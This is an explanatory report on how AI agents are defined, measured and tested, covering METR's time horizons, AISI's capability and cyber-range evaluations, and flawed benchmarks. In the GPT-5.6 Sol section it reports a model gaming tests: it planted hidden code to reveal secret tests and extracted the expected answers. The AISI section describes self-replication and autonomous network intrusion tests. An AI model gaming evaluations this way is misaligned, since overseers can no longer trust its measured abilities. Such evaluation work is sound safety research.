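# Measuring and tracking AI agents: capability, deployment and government risk assessment

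## What is measured when AI agents are monitored?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, sending an email or making a payment. Most agents today run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT. If a supplier complains, an agent with access to the mail account can send a reply itself, where a chatbot would draft one for someone to send. Developers, researchers and governments now track agents over time, which can mean testing what agents can do, counting the tools and products on offer, watching how people use them, or recording the harm or benefit that follows.

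A tool is a function that lets an agent read, analyse or change something outside the model. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a tool call as a response from the agent that triggers a tool to run. To pay a bill, for example, the model outputs the name of a payment tool and the details it needs, such as the amount and account number. Software outside the model then runs the tool and returns the result. This software is called the harness, and it also supplies the agent's memory and instructions. A model may do well under one harness and badly under another, so a test score measures the model and harness together. Researchers also use "harness" for the software that administers a test. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, for instance, runs agents through nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) on one shared harness, partly because test set-ups and costs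 otherwise differ too much for a fair comparison.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools to any agent that connects to it. A bank might publish one with a tool for reading a balance and another for making a transfer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models. Its study *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts MCP tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, such as by editing a file, sending a message or steering a drone.

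### Three definitions of an agent

In September 2026, Lassiter and Bent found that there was still no standard definition of an AI agent. OpenAI emphasizes delegation in its definition ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic has stressed that the model directs its own process and choice of tools. Researchers may therefore test quite different systems and call them all agents.

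The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, tried to find common ground among definitions of AI agents in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). The trade news site PPC Land, in *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is and the gaps no one admits*, reports that the review covered 18 sources. All 18 mentioned objectives and outputs, usually in the form of actions, and most also mentioned autonomy. Influence on the environment and the ability to adapt came up often, while data and input came up in only four. The OECD's synthesis describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapt as circumstances change. The OECD reserves "agentic AI" for several co-ordinated agents that divide up a complex task and work on it over long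 periods. The synthesis is useful as a description of what people mean by "agent", but less useful to a statistician, because "a degree of autonomy" sets no minimum.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent more plainly, as an "AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". The company chose this definition because it could apply it to its own records. Anthropic can see and count the individual tool calls that its customers' software requests, but it often cannot see how that software works or which calls belong to the same job. The definition is broad enough to cover both a system that makes one trivial tool call under close supervision and one that works alone for hours.

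A stricter approach comes from Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of widely used agents. They drew their criteria from earlier research, including Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, who had described agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. The Index has environmental interaction in place of efficacy, and a system must satisfy all four criteria:

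- Autonomy: the system does most of a task independently, though it may still rely on the user for critical decisions.
- Goal complexity: it can pursue a high-level objective, which in practice means that it reliably makes at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.
- Environmental interaction: it has write access to a computer and can choose its tools.
- Generality: it copes with under-specified instructions and adapts to new tasks.

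The Index then also screens agents for public interest or commercial importance, availability, and general usefulness. It includes 30 of the 95 candidates.

Whether GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, counts as an agent depends on the definition. Under Anthropic's definition, it is an agent whenever it edits files or runs code. PPC Land reports that respondents to the 2025 developer survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, also put it among their most-used agent tools, although the survey defined agents as software that needs little or no direct human intervention. Staufer and colleagues exclude GitHub Copilot as a coding-only tool but include Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, reasoning that people can use it for general work by having it write code. The choice of definition can therefore add everyone who uses GitHub Copilot to a count of agent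 users or leave them all out.

The definitions agree that an AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions in pursuit of a goal, with some independence from step-by-step instruction. That is enough for discussion, but anyone who publishes a count still has to publish the rule for what was counted.

### Capability, supply, use and results

A firm might want an agent to pay its invoices. The agent would read each invoice from a mailbox, check it against the purchase order, and instruct the bank to pay it.

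Capability is what an agent can do under test conditions. A tester could write several hundred invoices with known right answers, include some duplicates and forgeries, and count how many the agent handles correctly. The result depends on the scoring rule. In MultiCAT-Bench, a benchmark described by Lassiter and Bent, a response is correct if the task needed no tool and the agent called none, or if every tool and every detail matches the reference answer. Accuracy is the number of fully correct responses divided by the number of tasks. Other scores in the same benchmark only check whether the agent named the right tool. Suppliers presumably care about the strict rule, since an agent that always picks the payment tool but gets the amount wrong on one invoice in five would score 80% by that rule and 100% on tool names.

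Monitors can also track which tools people have built for agents, many of which are public. Stein finds MCP servers from payment companies such as PayPal and Stripe, and tools that let an agent send cryptocurrency. Anyone can count these in public repositories without access to companies' records. AISI tracked transaction tools this way in a trial with the UK's financial authorities. The existence of a payment tool shows that someone can connect an agent to a payment system, but not that anyone has done so.

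Deployment is the use of agents for real tasks. Measuring it would involve finding out, for example, how many firms let an agent pay invoices, how many payments it makes, and who approves them. Company logs contain some of this information, and surveys provide some more. Download counts are a rougher substitute, because a download records only an installation, after which the tool might handle ten thousand invoices or none. Download data are also incomplete. Stein could match only 3,854 of 19,388 MCP servers to download data, and servers that run remotely and connectors that a chatbot provider has already installed mostly leave no download record.

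Results are the hardest to observe. For the invoice agent, they include late fees avoided, money lost to fraud, and the hours clerks now spend on something else. The bank, the firm and its suppliers hold this information, and the model's developer seldom sees it. Anthropic, for example, could observe Claude ordering financial trades but could not tell whether the trades went through. Growth in use does not show that results are good. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?*, the OECD's summary of its own paper, warns against confusing adoption with maturity.

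Governments would want to keep measuring agents after release mainly because tests before release deal almost entirely with capability. The invoice agent exists only once a firm connects a released model to a bank account and decides what the agent may do without asking. Stein argues that an agent's tools determine the range of harm it can do. A model that tends to err can mislead its user, but it needs a payment tool to empty an account. After release, developers add tools, users supervise less closely, and more firms adopt agents. Many agents also run on the same few models, so one faulty update could produce the same error in thousands of firms on the same day, which no test of a single agent would reveal. Stein notes that such large-scale effects are still mostly theoretical. Anthropic, which has a commercial stake in how governments regulate agents, likewise says that much of what it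 found in use could not have been revealed by pre-release testing alone. The earlier tests are still needed because they can catch a fault before it costs anyone money. According to PPC Land, the OECD also wants cross-country indicators on job postings, incidents, investment and research output.

### What makes a good indicator

An indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly, in the same way, to show the state or trend of something that matters. Often that thing cannot be measured directly, so people measure a proxy instead. Anthropic uses the time that Claude Code works before it stops as a proxy for autonomy, and calls it an imperfect one. The time also depends on the model's speed and the task's difficulty, so a faster model finishes sooner without being any less independent, and the same model runs longer when a user gives it a harder task.

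A leading indicator tends to change before the outcome it is used to predict. Stein proposes public MCP tools as a leading indicator. In Stein's example, an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 5 December 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI built calendar tools into their own products in April and August 2025. Four to eight months' warning would be useful to a regulator. But this is a single case, picked with hindsight, and it doesn't show how many public tools never reached a mainstream product.

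An indicator must first measure what it is meant to measure. Stein observes that user surveys often fail to separate the use of a language model from the use of an agent, so a clerk who asks a chatbot to word a payment reminder and a firm whose agent makes the payments may give the same answer. Time figures can also measure different things. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of work in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. It cautions against comparing the two figures directly, because METR's measures how long the task takes a human and its own measures elapsed time.

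A measure also has to stay comparable over time, and the survey evidence is weak on this point. In 2026 Stack Overflow changed its general question on AI to ask about "AI tools or AI agents". It also stopped asking respondents whether they were developers by profession, so Our World in Data, in *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, had to switch to people who write code as a primary part of their job. A trend line through those years therefore combines answers to two different questions from two different populations. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) measures the use of agents more directly. It reports that 14% of respondents used agents at work daily in the 2025 survey and 37% did in April 2026. However, the later figure comes from a separate pulse survey, and some of the rise may reflect who answered, though only a very unrepresentative sample could account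 for all of it. Catalogues also change their criteria. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (2025) let its compilers include some systems at their discretion. The next edition had stricter rules and listed fewer systems, even though the number of agents was growing quickly.

Finally, a reader has to know the denominator. Ten mistaken payments are an error rate of 1% among a thousand payments, but 0.001% among a million. Software development accounts for 67% of the public tools that Stein counted, 90% of downloads, and nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. These figures can all be right because they are shares of different things. Anthropic sampled individual tool calls, so a programming job with hundreds of file edits counts for far more in its sample than an invoice that takes three calls to pay.

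### Degrees of autonomy

How independently an agent works is among the most useful things to know about it and among the hardest to quantify. Other researchers often use the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user. To show that the level is a choice, the paper keeps the model, the tools and the request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) fixed and varies only the user's role. The last column below applies the same roles to the invoice agent.

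| Level and user's role | The research report, after Feng and colleagues | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and leads the work; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | A clerk handles each invoice and asks the agent to fill in the form |
| 2. Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan and divide the tasks; the user can take over at any time | The agent takes routine invoices, the clerk takes disputed ones |
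| 3. Consultant | The agent leads and asks for guidance; the user can comment or pause it but not take over | The agent prepares the payments and asks which suppliers come first |
| 4. Approver | The agent stops only for a login, an obstacle or a consequential decision | The agent pays, but needs a signature above a set amount |
| 5. Observer | The agent delivers the finished report; the user can read the logs and switch it off | The agent pays everything; the clerk can read the log or shut it down |

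On this view, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one that does calculations in the background all day has a lot. The Index requires at least Level 2. According to PPC Land, the OECD paper instead grades individual actions by whether the system only recommends them, acts after approval, acts unless a human stops it, or acts alone. The two scales do not correspond exactly. An agent that needs approval for each payment is at the OECD's second level, but its level on the other scale also depends on who plans the work.

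Feng and colleagues suggest using an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level of autonomy. The tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent alone. If it passes, it is at Level 5. If it fails, a standby user helps, at first only with approvals, then with advice, then with a share of the work, until the agent reaches the mark. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that autonomy is separate from capability, because harder tasks or a higher pass mark would lower an agent's level even if its design stayed the same. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that co-ordinates the agent, without running the agent. That is cheaper and safer, but Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how user and agent interact.

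Anthropic treats an agent's autonomy as a property of its deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the product's design and the user's habits. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can turn this off. Two firms with the same product can therefore run it at different levels of autonomy, and a regulator who knows only which product they bought cannot tell what those levels are.

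## How long a task can an AI agent complete?

METR's time horizon is probably the most widely quoted measure of what AI agents can do. It is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, although the agent usually finishes several times faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed the measure because benchmark scores were rising fast and it was unclear what the rise meant for real work.

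### From tasks to a time horizon

METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its results. It first chooses tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task must be self-contained, and a program must be able to score the result. A long task must also be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as separate one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault that you can understand only if you know what has already failed.

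METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task is two hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked. Because these people are new to each task, a two-hour task is two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the code might need much less.

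Next, METR connects the model to a harness, tests the two together on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, compared with around eight times in the original study. METR uses automated checks and human reviewers to look for runs in which the agent cheated. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

Each run is now a success or a failure on a task of known length. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The curve is S-shaped and falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. The logarithm makes every doubling of task length a step of the same size. One way to write the curve is:

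P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H / t)))

P(t) is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% time horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how steeply P falls each time t doubles. When t equals H, the logarithm is zero and P is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which P is 80%.

For Claude Opus 4.5, METR published a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on its original suite of tasks. The rest of this example is arithmetic on those two figures, not a result that METR reported:

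- 289 minutes is 10.7 times 27 minutes, or 3.42 doublings.
- At 80%, the odds of success are four to one. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the slope is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling.
- A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, which gives a success rate of about 72%.
- An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer, which gives about 43%.

The success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at 289 minutes. With this slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third, so Opus 4.5 would fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks but still complete two in five tasks that take a full working day.

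The percentages also average over very uneven results. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range around its horizon at the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

The formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an agent by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a flexible curve to data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere rose by a nearly constant amount per doubling. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an agent than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both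 are tenfold increases.

### The measured values

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee listed rounded values from METR's chart. The table below adds Claude Mythos Preview, which METR put on the chart in May.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
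| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | Released December 2025 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Most of the increase from GPT-4 to o1 falls in the range that Fithian found to be nearly flat, so the early part of the series probably overstates how much harder the tasks became.

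The later estimates are very uncertain. In November 2025, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is even wider, from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR urged readers to take the organisation's warnings about noise literally. Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as GPT-5.2 after only two months, but the interval was so wide that Lee could not tell whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical artefact.

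A model's estimated time horizon also depends on the version of the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger task suite in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models measured on the old one. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 289 minutes to 320, and GPT-5 from 137 to 214, although neither model had changed. Most of the new estimates lay within the old confidence intervals, but mainly because those intervals were wide.

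In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A full 20% reduction would take Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes to 256. Recent models' horizons are more sensitive to such modelling choices because these models pass most of the tasks, leaving few results to determine where the curve crosses 50%. Anyone who quotes a time horizon should therefore give the version of the task suite and say whether the figure predates the correction.

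### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it cannot. By February 2026 it was running out of tasks that models could not do, and in its progress report for that month it described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Of the suite's 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Only five tasks in the suite are as long as 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

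The shortage of tasks began earlier. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The subject of each task was public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. A researcher on the original study explained the small number in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, saying that the team wanted a result people could interpret and made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. That was reasonable for a research paper, but governments and investors now draw much stronger conclusions from the chart than those error bars support.

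### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. METR's summary (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a forbidden strategy, to score better without solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

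METR's result depended almost entirely on what it did with these runs. R&D World reports all three versions:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR does not regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement. The lowest puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Leaving the runs out removes data from some of the most informative tasks, so it is not a neutral choice. The missing data is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

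It's hard to say which rule is right, because they suit different purposes. A firm that wants a job done properly should count a cheating run as a failure. That usual rule is more of a problem for a government that wants to know what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task honestly, in which case the rule understates its ability. METR adds that how often a model cheats can also depend on the wording of the test prompts.

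In August, METR's page still had no time horizon for several recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. METR says it has limited capacity and that the chart is not a complete record of the most capable systems. For its pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR instead used five long or open-ended tasks. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and another was to rate a set of conceptual arguments.

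METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. It also reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and some that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Longer tasks should let METR measure stronger models, but if their lengths are mostly estimates, the time horizons will be only as accurate as those estimates.

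### Do the results carry over to real work?

Almost all of METR's tasks involve software or technical research. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart therefore shows little about general intelligence. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer through its ordinary interface. It found similar exponential growth in time horizons, though their lengths varied widely and much of the data was less robust than METR's own. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. This is a fair defence of the trend, but Marcus's objection still applies to any particular figure, because a 12-hour horizon in programming does not show how an agent would handle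 12 hours of bookkeeping.

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial even for software. He draws on METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program scores every result, no task involves working or competing with other agents, few require the agent to economise on a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. The invoice agent of the previous section would face all the difficulties the tasks leave out, since suppliers dispute bills and a payment to a fraudster is hard to recover. METR accepts much of this. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

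Witkin also objects that METR took its human times from a small and biased sample of its peers. METR's contractors were unusual, as most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert who knows the project would need, because the contractors lacked context. If all the times were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the growth rate would not change. The error matters more if it varies with task length, and METR has few timings to check for the longest tasks.

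Judging by companies' own records, agents seem to do considerably worse on real work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The curve worked out above for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, gives about 57% on a three-hour task and 47% on a six-hour one. Newer agents thus did worse on real research at OpenAI than the curve gives for an older model on METR's tests. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI estimated how long its tasks would take people, and success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

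Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates a much larger gap. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. But he inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on a broader index of benchmarks, so any error in that conversion also affects his ratios. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead of measuring horizons. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of the six lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

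METR's November update supports the same conclusion. METR researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a program can check, which may be why coding has improved faster than judgment. If so, a time horizon measured on automatically scored tasks will tend to overstate what agents can do.

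Marcus's other main complaint is that 50% is too low a bar for work that has to be reliable. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter but have grown at a similar rate, and it expects the same pattern at stricter levels. It has not published a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, nearly all very short, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about two minutes at 95% success and about seven seconds at 99%. Neither figure is very reliable, because Fithian's results suggest that the formula fits badly in that part of the curve.

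How much this matters depends on how hard it is to find a mistake. A programmer with good automatic tests can run an agent several times and keep a version that works, so a 50% success rate may already save hours. An accounts department that lets an agent pay invoices unsupervised would need a success rate far above 95%, and METR's chart is of little use to it.

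## What do benchmarks and government tests of agents show?

A time horizon sums up many skills in one number. Governments often have narrower questions, such as whether an agent could break into a company's network or help a novice in a laboratory. AISI tests for such skills directly, sometimes before the developer releases the model.

### The *Frontier AI Trends Report*

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on its work with more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025) presents the report as an authoritative picture of what such systems can and cannot do, but AISI does not name the models and asks readers not to treat the results as a forecast.

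Some tests are sets of questions. In others, a model with tools works through a task on its own in a simulated environment. Each model usually tries each task ten times, and AISI averages the success rates and plots the best result any model had achieved by each date. The table adds two newer cyber results for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the expert-level figure, and The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* gives the apprentice-level one.

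| Test | Early result | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9%, late 2023 | 50%, late 2025; about 85%, April 2026 |
| Expert-level cyber tasks | No successes before April 2025 | 73%, April 2026 |
| Eleven tasks related to self-replication | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, summer 2025 |
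| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below PhD-level experts, 2022 | Up to 60% above them, 2025 |

An expert-level task requires at least ten years' experience. In April 2026, AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) on each expert-level attempt but only 2.5 million on easier ones, so results at the two levels are not directly comparable.

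Self-replication means that a model copies itself to other computers. AISI tests simplified versions of the steps involved, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep the copy running. AISI therefore thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

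The biology figures are relative to experts, who scored only 38% on these questions, so a score 60% higher is still only about 61%. Answering questions is also different from doing the work. When AISI asked agents to design plasmids (rings of DNA used in genetic engineering), the agents could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled to assemble a complete design.

AISI's studies of people may be more informative for a government. In one study, non-experts who used an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol as a group with only the internet. Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that slightly more than half of the AI group did.

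AISI said in the report that it aimed to publish regular editions, but its list of publications had no second edition in late November 2026. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so anyone who wants current results has to piece them together from AISI's posts on individual models.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

Most of AISI's cyber tasks test one skill at a time. To test whether an agent can link many steps, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the agent has to take over. The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended corporate network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026). The newer results for both ranges come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*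 (May 2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) introduced a harder range.

| Range | Length and defences | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 32 steps, weak defences | April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10. May: a newer version of it, 6 of 10; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | 7 steps | April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, none. May: the newer version, 3 of 10 |
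| Zero Energy | Strong defences and no planted route | December 2026: GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol, none |

Counting only completed runs hides partial progress. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. Failures can also be hard to interpret. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower, so its failure showed little about how it would handle industrial equipment.

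Ten attempts is a small sample, so an agent that succeeds in three of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as three successes against six would occur more than a third of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version had improved.

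The two Astra models succeeded in all 23 runs that they finished on the Zero Energy cyber range, so chance cannot explain the results. An unrelated fault cut short one other run, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI had spent five months building the range. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The median time and cost of a run fell from 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

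AISI called these results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A better harness, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve them. But some features of the test made it easier than a real attack. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. The network had automatic protection but no security team to respond to an intrusion, and AISI had disabled the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions of the models. The results are therefore a floor for this network as AISI configured it, and a better-defended network might have withstood the attack.

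The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar view. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, as saying that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, and were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He still urged organisations to strengthen their defences, partly because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

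Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, measured evasion, which Zero Energy did not test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 52% on evasion tasks, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra was much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, while AISI saw the same model take over a hardened network in every completed run. The two testers evidently set different standards for a hardened target, so a minister who read only one of the assessments could get the wrong impression.

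### Computer use and paid work

Most people who use agents want help with more ordinary work. Four public benchmarks cover parts of it.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scoring | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, now in version 2.0 | Using desktop programs, for example to edit a spreadsheet | A script checks the final state of the computer | Side effects that the script does not look for |
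| Terminal-Bench | Technical jobs at a command line, such as building software | Automated tests check the result | Whether a colleague could understand and maintain the work |
| GDPval | Pieces of professional work from 44 occupations | Professionals compare the result with a human's, without knowing which is which | Asking for missing information and revising after feedback |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects, such as a video or an architectural design | People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result | Projects that require discussion with the client or a team |

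GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, both published in autumn 2025, test AI on paid work but produced very different results. On GDPval, professionals judged the best model's work at least as good as a human's in nearly half of the comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. GDPval gives the model a well-specified task and any files it needs, while the Remote Labor Index asks for an entire project, often in formats that models handle badly. Both figures are too old to show what agents can do now, but the gap between them still matters because estimates of how many jobs agents could do depend heavily on which tasks a benchmark includes and what counts as a pass.

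*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, claims the best results yet on computer use, browsing and professional work, but these are a developer's claims about its own product.

### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of coding agents. It has 500 real software problems, and automated tests decide whether the agent has solved each one. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark reports that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests, which rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. When scores leveled off at around 85%, agents were running out of problems with valid tests, but a government might have concluded that their abilities had reached a limit.

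OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. The two faults do not cancel out, because they affect different problems and different models. OpenAI has a stake in the benchmark, which ranks its models, but Epoch AI also rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. In another audit, OpenAI found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

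### One model, two scores

On the day GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent has to work out what to do in unfamiliar, game-like environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, which used features that OpenAI had designed to manage what the model keeps in its working memory. In its announcement, OpenAI gave the higher figure and said that Astra "saturates" the benchmark.

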